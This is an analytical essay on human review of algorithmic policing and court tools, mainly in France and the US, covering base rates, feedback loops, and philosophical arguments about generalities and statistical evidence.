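# Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decisions in Policing and Criminal Justice

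## How algorithms enter police decisions and where a person stands

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in policing and criminal justice means that a person reviews a computer system's output about an individual or place before police or courts act on it. Police forces use such systems to direct patrols, choose cars to stop and identify faces in video. Some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or offend again. Laws in many places require a person to make the final decision. This requirement leaves open whether that person adds anything the machine lacks or does more in practice than approve its output.

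An algorithm in this setting is any fixed procedure that turns data into an output. It may be a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand, or software that derived its rules from millions of records. The output is usually a number, a ranking, a list of candidates or an alert rather than a decision, and an officer, prosecutor or judge then has to decide how to respond.

### The main kinds of system

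Statewatch, a British civil-liberties organisation, uses a definition of predictive policing that covers both places and people. Place-based prediction estimates how likely crime is in particular locations, and person-based prediction estimates how likely a person or group is to commit an offence or be the victim of one. Both produce risk scores, and police concentrate on the places or people that score high.

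Smart Police, which the Nantes company Edicia sells to French municipal forces, is an example of a place-based system. The French digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net investigated it, along with other systems, in *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025). According to Numerama's *Smart Police, le logiciel de police prédictive qui inquiète*, the software's predictive module is supposed to forecast where and when offences will happen precisely enough for a force to allocate its officers.

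A recent example of person-based prediction comes from the US Border Patrol. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported, in a story relayed on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, that units of the agency analyse people's financial activity and other data. They pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime.

Face matching compares a face in one image with a file of photographs and reports those similar enough to pass a set threshold. A match is a lead, and somebody still has to establish who the person is. After rioting and looting in French cities on 17 October 2026, the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that investigators would compare police mugshots with images from social media, according to an AFP dispatch in Khaleej Times, *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026).

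Video and sensor systems raise an alert when something fits a preset description or departs from the usual pattern. Automatic number-plate readers are the clearest current example. According to Clubic's *Une IA juge leur comportement au volant suspect, la police les arrête*, the American company Flock Safety says it has been able to flag unusual routes since July 2025, and its network reportedly has more than 335,000 readers. Newer software also searches old footage on request. The French police use Système V, a program that can pick out a looter from a typed prompt and process thousands of hours of video, according to Filankembo (2026), in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*.

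Other software produces text or intelligence for officers to work from. Draft One, sold by the American company Axon, writes a first draft of an officer's report from body camera audio. France has chosen ChapsVision's data platform, ArgonOS, to replace the one its intelligence services use from the American firm Palantir. In *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, Baba Aissa (2026) expects the changeover to take years. Even when such tools flag nobody, they shape the file that later decision-makers read.

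### From past records to a flag

A risk score is built from records of people whose later conduct the authorities know or believe they know. For example, a court system might have files on everyone it released before trial over five years, including who was arrested again. A program searches the files for features that tend to go with a new arrest, such as age, earlier convictions or missed hearings, and gives each feature a weight, and this set of weights is the learned pattern.

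When a new defendant arrives, the program applies the weights to his or her file and returns a score. A score of 0.3 means that roughly 30 in 100 people with similar entries were arrested again. With that score, the defendant is flagged if the court sets the threshold at 0.25 but not if it sets it at 0.35. Place-based systems work in much the same way, but they score a map square for a given week instead of a person. In face matching, the score measures how alike two images are.

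Someone has to choose the threshold, and that is a policy decision about how many innocent people the system may flag in order to catch one more guilty person. The force or the vendor typically sets one threshold for everybody before any case comes up. The officer who later reviews a flag may never learn what the threshold was.

### What a flag is worth: a worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Of 10,000 people, 1% will commit a serious offence. The system flags 80% of those who will and 5% of those who will not.

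| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will commit a serious offence | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Will not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The system flags 575 people, 80 correctly and 495 wrongly (false positives). Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 divided by 575, or about 14%.

The result surprises most people at first, because a system that catches 80% of offenders and errs on only 5% of everyone else seems good. The trouble is the base rate, the share of the whole group for which the predicted thing is true. Here it is 1%, so there are 99 harmless people for every future offender, and a small error rate applied to a very large group yields more people than a high success rate applied to a tiny one. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *h* of future offenders flagged and a share *f* of everyone else flagged:

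precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

At a base rate of 10%, the same system's precision rises to 64%. A vendor's test on a high-risk group is therefore weak evidence of how the product will perform on the general public.

A flagged person in the example is about 14 times as likely to offend as a person picked at random. The flag may well justify a second look, but it would be a poor reason to arrest anyone. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because the system classifies 94.85% of the 10,000 people correctly, while a system that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

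A reviewer who approves every flag approves 495 mistakes. To get every flagged case right, the reviewer would have to override the system, that is, depart from its recommendation, in about six cases out of seven. The reviewer never sees the 20 future offenders whom the system missed.

### What police records leave out

The example assumes that someone knows who committed a serious offence. Real systems have only records of reports, stops, arrests and convictions, which depend on where police looked as well as on where crime occurred. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas, studied the Los Angeles police and found that officers are more likely to notice and record incidents in public places, according to Newsbomb's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην αστυνόμευση ενδέχεται να ενισχύσει τις κοινωνικές ανισότητες*. Carolyn McKay of Sydney Law School, whom Newsbomb also cites, warns of a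 self-fulfilling prophecy. When a system marks a district as high-risk, police make more checks there and record more incidents. Those records go back into the system and confirm the mark, whether or not it was right.

In another invented example, two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. Police send 30 patrols to the first and 20 to the second, and each patrol records one offence, so the data show 30 offences against 20. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to the records will repeat the same split every month, and the error will persist. If the software instead sends all 50 patrols to the first district because it has more recorded offences, the records become 50 and 0, which appears to confirm the forecast.

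How much this feedback loop distorts a system depends on what the system predicts. Forecasts of car theft should suffer less than forecasts of drug dealing or disorder, because owners usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol was nearby, while police record drug dealing and disorder largely because an officer was there. Smart Police looks more exposed because its inputs include patrol locations and alerts from officers, alongside socio-economic indicators, weather and social media, according to Numerama, which drew on a user manual obtained by La Quadrature du Net. The manual does not explain how the module combines these inputs, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the loop is.

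### Prediction in France

France has tried several place-based systems and has scrapped or paused at least two of them. Etalab, a state data office, developed PredVol in 2015 to forecast car thefts. It was tested in the Val d'Oise, north of Paris, in 2016, and the authorities had scrapped it by 2018. The Gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural areas, began work in 2017 on PAVED, which forecast car thefts and burglaries. Trials began in several departments in 2018, but PAVED went "on hold" in 2019, shortly before a planned national launch. La Quadrature du Net also documents Risk Terrain Modelling, which the Paris police prefecture used to pick areas for action based on features such as shops, schools and metro stations. It also describes M-Pulse, which the city of Marseille developed with the company Engie to assess where it deploys its municipal police.

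Smart Police has spread furthest, if Edicia's own figure of 350 towns is right. Those towns are customers for a product that also handles administrative paperwork, so far fewer may use the predictive module.

La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns for a ban on all these systems, concludes that they appear to have little or no effect on crime. It also reports that the systems lack evaluation and that very few of its requests for official documents succeeded. Its conclusion is therefore best read as a lack of proof that the systems work, since nobody seems to have measured whether they fail.

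Blanvillain (2026), in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, reported on 21 October 2026 on the newest project, a French police trial of an AI to prevent riots. *¿Puede la IA predecir disturbios?*, from the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, describes the tools as still in development and cites no official or document, so it is unclear how far the trial has gone. According to laSexta, the tools would gather social media posts and look for places where tension is rising. Some could also recognise faces, locate mobile phones and follow particular people across security cameras, and the police would then check the results against official files such as criminal records. This would combine place-based and person-based prediction, and European Union law bans some forms of the latter.

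Attempts to predict protests from data predate the current unrest. *L'intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle arme de la gendarmerie contre les Gilets jaunes*, a 2019 article, describes Intact, a project in which computer scientists in Toulouse and linguists sorted social-media posts to anticipate protest movements. It also quotes a Gendarmerie officer, Rémy Nollet, who suggested that even anonymised phone data could reveal a crowd forming to attack police.

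Base rates strongly affect the precision of any such tool. *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (Mushro, 2026) reports that the Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people in 110 marches on 17 October. *France hands out swift verdicts in fast-track justice after riots*, in The Straits Times, reports that police arrested about 2,500 people that weekend. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that 2,500 of the marchers turned violent, a system with the invented error rates used above would flag 2,000 of them, along with more than 27,000 peaceful marchers. Only about 7% of the people flagged would be violent.

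### From a flag to bail

In the Paris region, a dozen specialists look for videos of looted shops on TikTok, Instagram and Discord, and can tap into 80,000 security cameras. One of them told AFP that he checks the location, tries to find the victim and the crime, and passes what he finds to the criminal investigation unit. A person has therefore made several choices before any search for a face in the video begins.

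An investigator may then run the face against the TAJ, the national police file of suspects and victims. La Quadrature du Net says the file holds almost 20 million records and around 10 million face photographs, and that police run more than 1,600 face searches a day. With that many photographs, a false-match rate of one in a million would still return about ten wrong faces per search. So the investigator has to compare the images closely and look for evidence independent of the software, such as where the candidate was that evening. A mistake caught at this stage does the least harm, because police have not yet acted on the match.

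The next step is the stop, where the officer can let the person go if the grounds for an identity check no longer hold. French law requires either a link to an offence or objective evidence of a risk to public order. Sometimes the stop comes before the algorithm is used. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that the news outlet Disclose found officers photographing people during street checks and searching the TAJ on the spot, which the Code of Criminal Procedure does not allow. The Gendarmerie denies this.

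After an arrest, investigators can question the suspect and test an alibi. A prosecutor then decides whether to charge, and a judge decides whether to hold the accused until trial. In some countries, notably the United States, the judge may see a second algorithm's score for the risk that the accused will miss hearings or commit new offences. Each of these people can stop the process. Of the roughly 2,500 people arrested in France that weekend, 917 were facing prosecution by 21 October. The difference does not show how many errors were corrected, because some cases may have been pending and nobody has published how many of the arrests began with an algorithm.

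Later reviewers also depend on what earlier ones wrote down. Tristan Lawless, a defence lawyer in one of the fast-track trials, told reporters that his client's 50-page file was put together hastily and contained vague reports. A judge who reads that a suspect "was identified" may not learn that the identification began as one face match among several.

### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

A human is in the loop when no action follows from a system's output until a person has decided on it. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) explains that French law requires this for algorithmic video surveillance, where only a human operator may decide what follows an alert. A human is on the loop when the system acts on its own but a person watches and can stop it. An example would be patrol software that redirected cars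 every hour unless a supervisor cancelled the order. The human is absent when the output takes effect without anyone looking at it, as would happen if a program issued fines and mailed them automatically.

These labels apply to individual steps, so a single case can contain all of them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against number-plate surveillance, described several stops that illustrate this in a report of October 2026 that Clubic summarises. In one, an officer stopped Grace Knowles, who was driving from New Orleans towards Florida, for staying too long in the left-hand lane. Software had flagged her vehicle, and the screen in the officer's car showed a map of her movements. The officer was in the loop because he chose to make the stop. But he had to justify it only by her lane use, and no step in the process required anyone to ask whether her route was really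 suspicious. The ACLU picked its cases to make a point, so they don't show how common such stops are, but they do show that a human decision can follow a flag without being a review of it.

Staffing also affects the role a person plays. In Aulnay-sous-Bois, outside Paris, 23 municipal agents work in shifts around the clock to watch 550 cameras, according to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*. The mayor wants to bring back alert software, tested by the town between 2021 and 2023, that directs operators to one feed at a time. An operator who works this way is in the loop for whatever the software flags, but the other feeds may go unwatched. The town's police chief thinks that in ten years there may be no humans monitoring the cameras.

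An operator can be present and have full authority but still approve whatever the system produces, whether from haste or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This operator is formally in the loop, but meaningful oversight also requires the reviewer to have the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and to use them.

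## Ganascia's argument that machines deal in generalities

Reviewing a flag takes time, and is worthwhile only if the reviewer can contribute something the software lacks. One argument, which draws on the views of the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, is that machines deal in generalities, while an officer or a judge has to decide a particular case. If that is right, better software would not remove the need for a person, because even more accurate predictions would still be generalities.

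Ganascia is professor emeritus of computer science at Sorbonne University, and he chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, from 2016 to 2021, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*. He now chairs the ethics committee of France Travail, the state employment agency. His reservations are those of a specialist who wrote theses on knowledge-based systems in 1983 and machine learning in 1987.

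### What Ganascia told parliament

On 7 November 2018, Ganascia gave evidence about medicine to deputies who were preparing a revision of France's bioethics law (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 59*, 2018). He said that machine learning works mainly by induction, which is reasoning from the particular to the general. Developers supply labelled examples, and the program generalises from them. He called this kind of learning very limited. Machines stay inside a given frame and, in translation, "only use the descriptors that have been supplied to them". A descriptor is a feature that somebody chose to record, such as a patient's age. Ganascia left open whether a machine might one day change its own descriptors, but he thought it extremely far off.

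Following the philosopher John Stuart Mill, he said that induction is legitimate only if the examples represent the situations in which people will apply the result. Even then, a program may pick up a correlation that isn't causal. People who use sunscreen get more skin cancer, for instance, because they spend more time in the sun. With very large sets of examples, he said, nobody can be sure they have excluded hidden factors like this one.

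Ganascia also told the deputies that people should oppose any drift towards machines deciding in their place, as in the future imagined by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, where automatic diagnosis outperforms doctors and insurers warn doctors that they depart from the machine's diagnosis at their own legal risk. He held that the patient's care was the doctors' responsibility, even though he cited a system that recognised melanomas from phone photographs more reliably than 21 dermatologists.

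### The argument in four steps

Applied to policing, these remarks suggest the following argument. It is a reconstruction, and the wording is not Ganascia's.

1. A learned system's output about a person depends only on recorded features, so the person counts as a member of the class of people who share them.
2. A policing decision concerns one person, whose circumstances may include facts that nobody recorded.
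3. No general rule settles its own application to a case that its makers did not foresee.
4. So a person must judge the case.

Suppose a number-plate network flags a car that has driven between a port and a motorway junction after midnight on eleven nights in a month. In past records, drivers with that pattern were often carrying drugs. This driver works late and then visits her father in a hospice near the port. The database holds plates, times and places, but doesn't show where she goes after she parks. An officer who asks her can find out in a minute and confirm it with a phone call.

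Here the officer supplies a missing fact, which is what steps 1 and 2 are about. Step 3 raises a different problem. If the officer already knows about the hospice but force policy requires a search of every car with this pattern, he has all the facts and a rule that fits them badly. More data might solve the first problem, because the network could in principle obtain the hospice's visitor log, but it would not solve the second.

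### Older and fuller versions

In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that every law is general, and that on some matters no general statement can be correct. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because human affairs are irregular. When the general wording fits a case badly, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gives the example of a law against wounding with iron. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring has broken the letter of that law, though hardly its purpose.

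Equity in this sense is a narrow power, in which the judge asks what the lawmaker would have wanted, not what he himself would prefer. At the start of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that good laws should leave as little as possible to judges, because lawmakers can deliberate at length, whereas judges decide at short notice and may be swayed by friendship or hatred. An officer at the roadside has even less time. Aristotle therefore supports letting somebody correct a rule, but gives little reason to prefer personal judgement in general.

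Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied a similar idea to automated decisions in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, first published in 2020. He argues that a human in the loop can serve a value that a better algorithm could not. This value is individual justice, the principle that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits rather than extrapolate from earlier ones. A system that learned everything it uses from earlier cases cannot do this, however accurate it becomes. But Binns treats individual justice as one of several parts of justice, and it can conflict with the others. If two conscientious judges each look closely at the particulars, one may release a defendant while the other detains someone whose file is almost identical, and the detained defendant could fairly complain of inconsistency.

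The same contrast appears in French legal debate. *Justice et intelligence artificielle* (2022) describes AI as a way to rationalise and process in bulk, while justice is supposed to give each case an individual answer. It gives this as one reason French courts were late to adopt AI, along with a shortage of resources and a sometimes irrational fear of the machine.

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, has a more radical objection. She and Thomas Berns argue in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013) that government by statistics collects fragments of behaviour, assembles them into profiles and acts on what people might do, without ever addressing them as people who could explain themselves. By that standard, a correct flag has the same defect as a wrong one, and a reviewer at the end of the process would not remove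 it unless he spoke to the driver.

### Reading the whole file

The first premise is true of older risk scores. If a bail tool uses nine entries, two defendants with the same nine entries get the same score, even if they differ in other ways.

Adding entries to a profile makes the class of people it describes smaller. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations (2²⁰), and 33 allow 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, so a detailed enough profile can describe exactly one person. According to the introduction to Élucid's interview with Nathan Genicot, *Le profilage algorithmique constitue l'envers de la solidarité*, algorithmic profiling is presented as assessing people as individually as possible. Genicot published a history of the practice in 2026, titled *Des règles sur mesure* ("made-to-measure rules"). But the program still has to generalise when a profile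 fits only one person. No earlier case matches that profile, so the program has to estimate the outcome from people who resemble this person in some respects, using weights it learned from all of them.

Many working systems are far less fine-grained than that. Tarun Wig, co-founder of Innefu Labs, a Delhi company that supplies the city's police, says in NDTV's *How Law Enforcement Is Using AI To Solve Crimes* that AI narrows the field of suspects from 20 million people to 600,000 or 700,000 repeat offenders. That is about 3% of the population, or six or seven people for each of the 104,000 officers he mentions. The shorter list may help an investigator, but people are on it because of their past offences, which are a very weak reason to think that any one of them committed the crime at hand.

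Systems that can work through an entire case file are a harder test of Ganascia's argument. Exterro, a digital forensics company, told Axios that the FBI used its platform in the 48 hours between the attempted assassination of Donald Trump at the White House Correspondents' Dinner and the filing of charges. Investigators typically use the platform to sift messages from seized devices, social media accounts and other traces linked to a case, according to NDTV. The British government says AI cut the analysis of 800 hours of video in an abduction case to about three hours, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* (24 Kanal, 2026).

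Software of this kind can use information beyond a short list of entries chosen in advance. A language model that reads a bail file might find a hospital letter on page 40 that explains a missed hearing, although no risk score has a box for hospital letters. Ganascia's remark about descriptors therefore needs qualifying. Current systems form their own internal features from raw text and images, but they still cannot use anything missing from the material they receive.

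When a language model responds to a detail in a case file, it is partly attending to the case and partly applying a finer generality. A detail found only in that file changes the result, which is much of what people mean when they ask for individual attention, but the model weighs the detail using patterns in other people's texts. *La justice prédictive* (2017), a French legal commentary, reports a related criticism, that software which takes in a party's health or past conduct puts every element on the same level and fails to distinguish fact from law. The commentary finds some of this criticism alarmist. The criticism also has less force against a language model, which can at least sort facts from legal points when a user asks it to. How reliably it does so has to be tested, since the answer doesn't follow from a definition of "machine".

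Richer data can also take a system further from the individual. Flock Safety, the number-plate company, has built OS Investigate, which can combine camera data from more than 6,000 communities with police files, emergency calls and commercial databases. According to 24 Kanal, which relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED, an officer can search it in ordinary language without a name or a plate. One expert told WIRED that officers used to use cameras to check whether a particular car was wanted, and can now ask the algorithm to find people who fit a pattern of behaviour. The hospice visitor fits the pattern in the example.

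So the first premise still holds, but in a weaker form than in 2018, and the argument now depends more on the second. A model that reads every page still lacks any information the pages leave out. Some of those pages may have been written by software such as Draft One, which works from body camera audio and has no information about a suspect's limp unless somebody mentioned it aloud.

### Rules and unforeseen cases

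The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the third premise its best-known illustration in 1958. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Someone could write a second rule for applying the first, but the second rule will have doubtful cases of its own. Kant had argued more generally in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the skill of applying rules cannot consist of further rules, or the series would never end.

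Two of Ganascia's remarks to the deputies are hard to reconcile with this. To calm fears about the word "algorithm", he told them that a constitution is an algorithm, a sequence of logical operations that indicates what to do in each situation. If that were literally true, constitutional courts would have little to interpret. Perhaps the remark should not be given much weight, since he meant it to reassure. But he also said, about his own field of research, that it is entirely possible to build criteria based on human values into machine decisions. The third premise seems to come more from Aristotle than from Ganascia.

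Learned systems also fail differently from written rules. When a case arises that a written rule didn't foresee, people usually notice because they start arguing about what the rule means. A risk score prompts no such argument, since the program returns a number for any file it can process. Suppose a court's tool learned from adults with settled addresses in one city, and the defendant is a seasonal farm worker with no fixed address. The tool gives him 0.3, as it might give anyone. Mill's condition has failed, but unless the designers built in a warning for unusual cases, the judge's screen looks the same as it did for the previous defendant. Somebody has to notice that this man is unlike the people in the training data. This is partly a job for better software, but the software has to ship with the warning before anyone can rely on it.

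Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise as it stands. Rules don't cover unforeseen cases, but that doesn't mean people handle them well. An officer who meets something wholly new may do worse than the average built into the score. A language model can apply a loose standard such as "reasonable grounds" to new facts and produce reasons for its answer. The argument also needs the premise that the reviewer does better than the system in some recognisable kind of case.

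### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, described such a case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a certain professor a very high chance, say 90%, of going to the cinema on a given evening. An observer who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg should drop the forecast. The formula gives broken legs no weight because they are so rare that the data behind it contained few or none.

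The example works because anyone can verify a fracture, its effect on an evening out is close to certain, and the formula has not already counted it. The hospice visits meet these standards fairly well, because a phone call can confirm them, they explain the journeys, and the plate database has no record of them. An officer's impression that the driver seemed honest does much worse, because nobody can check it and it is only loosely linked to drug trafficking. A judge who lowers a defendant's risk estimate because the defendant has a steady job may be making the subtler mistake of counting employment twice, since the score may already include it.

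Attention to the individual case does not always lead to leniency, because a broken leg can also count against a person. An officer might discover that the driver with the innocent-looking route has a package from the port on the back seat.

In his book, Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well or better. He worried that experts see broken-leg cases too often, treating ordinary variation as exceptional and so losing the formula's advantage. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies in their 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, and only eight favoured the expert.

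A hypothetical example shows how the advantage disappears. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Ten of its 200 errors are real broken legs, and a reviewer who overrides only those ten raises the total to 810. Now suppose the reviewer also wrongly sees exceptions in 90 other cases, and the formula was right in 72 of them, its usual rate. Overriding those 90 makes 72 correct answers wrong and corrects 18 errors. The total falls to 756, which is 44 fewer than the formula got right alone, even though the reviewer caught every real exception.

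If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding the formula is worthwhile only when the new fact makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right. In policing the harms are seldom equal, and a court that thinks it worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one should accept weaker grounds for departing from a recommendation to detain. How judges' overrides turn out in practice is an empirical question.

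Meehl's warning also applies only to people who reject a formula's estimate. An officer who declines to arrest somebody because only 14% of flags are right, as in the earlier worked example, accepts the estimate but thinks 14% is too low for an arrest. That is a judgement about what a statistic can justify, which Meehl's studies of forecasting do not address.

### People generalise too

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, attacked this contrast in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that nobody ever judges a case without generalising. A juror who believes an eyewitness relies on a general view of how reliable people are when they see something in that light and at that distance. Schauer also discusses the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60 (the limit is now 65). Giving each pilot a medical test instead would replace one generalisation with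 a narrower one, because a test result predicts a pilot's fitness only on the basis of how other people with similar results have fared. For Schauer, the useful distinction is between generalisations with a sound statistical basis and those without one, though even a sound one may be wrong to use, as he argues of some uses of race.

Police work supports his view. Iannacci and Karanasios (2026) write in *Will AI tools make better police officers?* that what officers call gut policing is fast pattern recognition, which comes from training, colleagues and years of real incidents. Those incidents serve as officers' training data, but they are fewer than a machine's examples, nobody can audit them, and officers rarely learn what happened to the people they let go.

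People can also let a general label displace the particular facts without software. In June 2025 South Africa's Investigating Directorate Against Corruption arrested a police intelligence official, Brigadier Dineo Mokwele, along with a general and five others, on charges linked to her appointment. Prosecutors described her as an allegedly unqualified civilian. The directorate's head, Andrea Johnson, later conceded before a commission of inquiry that she had relied on incorrect information from her team and did not know all of Mokwele's qualifications, which reportedly included industrial engineering and mechatronics. She withdrew the phrase "token appointment" and apologised. Mohapi (2026), in *AI lessons for justice from the Andrea Johnson debacle*, compares the episode to a badly governed AI system, in which people treat a label as fact before anyone has tested it. His piece is an opinion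 column and relies on an exchange at the commission, not a finding by it. Still, Johnson's concession suggests that nobody had properly checked Mokwele's qualifications, although this would have been easy to do.

Schauer's reply defeats the claim that machines generalise and people do not. I think a more modest version of the argument survives. A reviewer and a risk score both generalise, but the reviewer can go and get another fact. The officer at the roadside can go beyond plates, times and places by asking the driver where she has been, and her answer may prompt a question that no designer thought to include. Ganascia's point about descriptors holds up better than the slogan about generalities, because it concerns the limits of the information available.

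Even this advantage need not remain exclusive to humans, since software could message the driver to ask for an explanation or query the hospice directly. The argument so far supports having a person or a machine ask such questions, but it does not establish that only a human may take responsibility for the result. That claim needs other grounds.

### What is left for the reviewer to do

The four steps, once corrected, justify having a reviewer look for relevant facts that the system did not have and judge whether they are strong enough to change the decision. The institution must tell the reviewer which facts the score already includes, or he will count some of them twice. It must also give him a source other than the file, such as the suspect, a witness or a telephone, and enough time to use it. Ganascia made a similar point to the deputies about electronic bracelets for people with early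 Alzheimer's disease. He said a bracelet can do a lot of good if people follow the wearer's movements, keep them confidential and can step in when something goes wrong. He wanted designers to plan that organisation together with the device.

A signature meets none of these demands. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on an airport waiting list after an airline's algorithm oversold a flight. Following procedure, staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list, without considering anyone's circumstances. Aloisi concluded that the human in the loop had become a mere spokesperson for the algorithm's law. If the third passenger had been on her way to a funeral, staff could have learned this by asking, but it would have made no difference. An analyst who approves number-plate flags from a screen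 is worse placed, because he never meets the driver and has no chance to hear about the hospice.

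## Whether a statistic can justify acting against one person

An officer who relies on the flag alone is acting only on a probability. In the example of 10,000 people, that probability was 14%, a poor reason to arrest anyone. Suppose that with a better system, 98% of the people flagged would go on to offend. If it still catches 80 of the 100 future offenders, it wrongly flags fewer than two of the other 9,900 people, compared with 495 under the old system. A reviewer who approved every flag would be right about 49 times in 50.

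No court could convict on those flags, whatever their precision, because they concern offences that nobody has committed yet. But suppose the 98% were the chance that a man took part in a burglary last Tuesday. Most people would still object to convicting him on that number alone, and judges usually would too. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether this objection makes sense, mostly using invented cases in which the number is the only evidence.

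### High odds and no verdict

*Prison Yard*, a Harvard problem for law students, comes from the law professor Charles Nesson. A distant witness sees a guard trip and knock himself out in a yard with 25 identically dressed prisoners. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, then comes out and mixes with them. The prosecutor charges one of the 25, with only this witness as evidence. The chance that the accused took part is 24 in 25, or 96%. Students have to decide whether the judge should acquit him before the jury considers the case.

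In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a civil case, in which a claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, so by that standard the organisers should win their claim against him. By the same reasoning, they should win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

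In Harvard's *Blue Bus*, based on a 1971 article by Laurence Tribe, a blue bus runs a driver off the road, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses on that route. The real case behind it began in 1941, when a bus forced Betty Smith into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, on a street where Rapid Transit ran the only bus line. The philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the state's highest court still found for the company, because "mathematical chances" were not enough.

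Probability alone can't explain how courts treat statistical evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare a company that owns 70% of the buses with a witness who is right about 70% of the time. Courts will find against the company on the witness's word but usually not on its market share. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, report that courts often refuse even to admit statistical evidence that makes a conclusion as probable as individual evidence would. Nesson, quoted in Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)*, pointed out that a jury might hear a case with only two prisoners in the yard, where the odds of guilt are much lower, if the prosecutor had further evidence that singled out the accused.

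Courts may be wrong to distrust purely statistical evidence. Schauer's reply that all judgement rests on generalisation suggests this, and some legal writers hold that all evidence is ultimately statistical. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) instead links the distrust to fairness, especially where the statistics don't form a coherent account of what happened. That describes the reaction well but doesn't justify it, since an unreliable witness can tell a very coherent story.

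### A causal link

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the act. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road in a town where Red Cab runs six in ten of the taxis. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no causal connection to the accident. But if a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's color would explain what she saw. The causal link can also run from the evidence to the act. If Red Cab had thrown a party for its drivers that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident.

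Thomson worries that a jury relying on a statistic may be right only by luck. Suppose Tice and Simonson, acting independently, shoot at a third man. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills the man. A jury that convicts Tice of murder because he fired 95 of the 100 pellets has good reason to think him guilty. But if he is guilty, the jury has been lucky, as is someone who correctly assures the holder of five of a hundred lottery tickets that he will lose. Jurors know that others will punish Tice because of their verdict, so Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that they need something closer to a guarantee, though she does not fully defend it. She does not object to statistical evidence in general. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and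 the firm's rejection of a particular applicant. She also accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic.

Her test distinguishes between kinds of police software that look alike on a screen. A score based on a man's age and address has no causal link to a particular burglary, so it fails. Earlier convictions are harder to classify, because a settled habit of burglary might explain both the old offences and the new one. The number-plate pattern in the hospice example would pass, since carrying drugs would explain the driver's trips to the port. But the trips are only weak evidence about the driver, because visits to her sick father would explain them equally well.

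### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost. She does know once she has read the results in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint leaves her with the same risk of error. If her ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses and would still have lost the case.

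Yet Enoch and colleagues don't think that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one with the better theory of knowledge and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge. They instead defend the courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone by appealing to incentives. If 98% of a crowd climbed the fence and a court will convict on that figure, then John, who is still outside, faces conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

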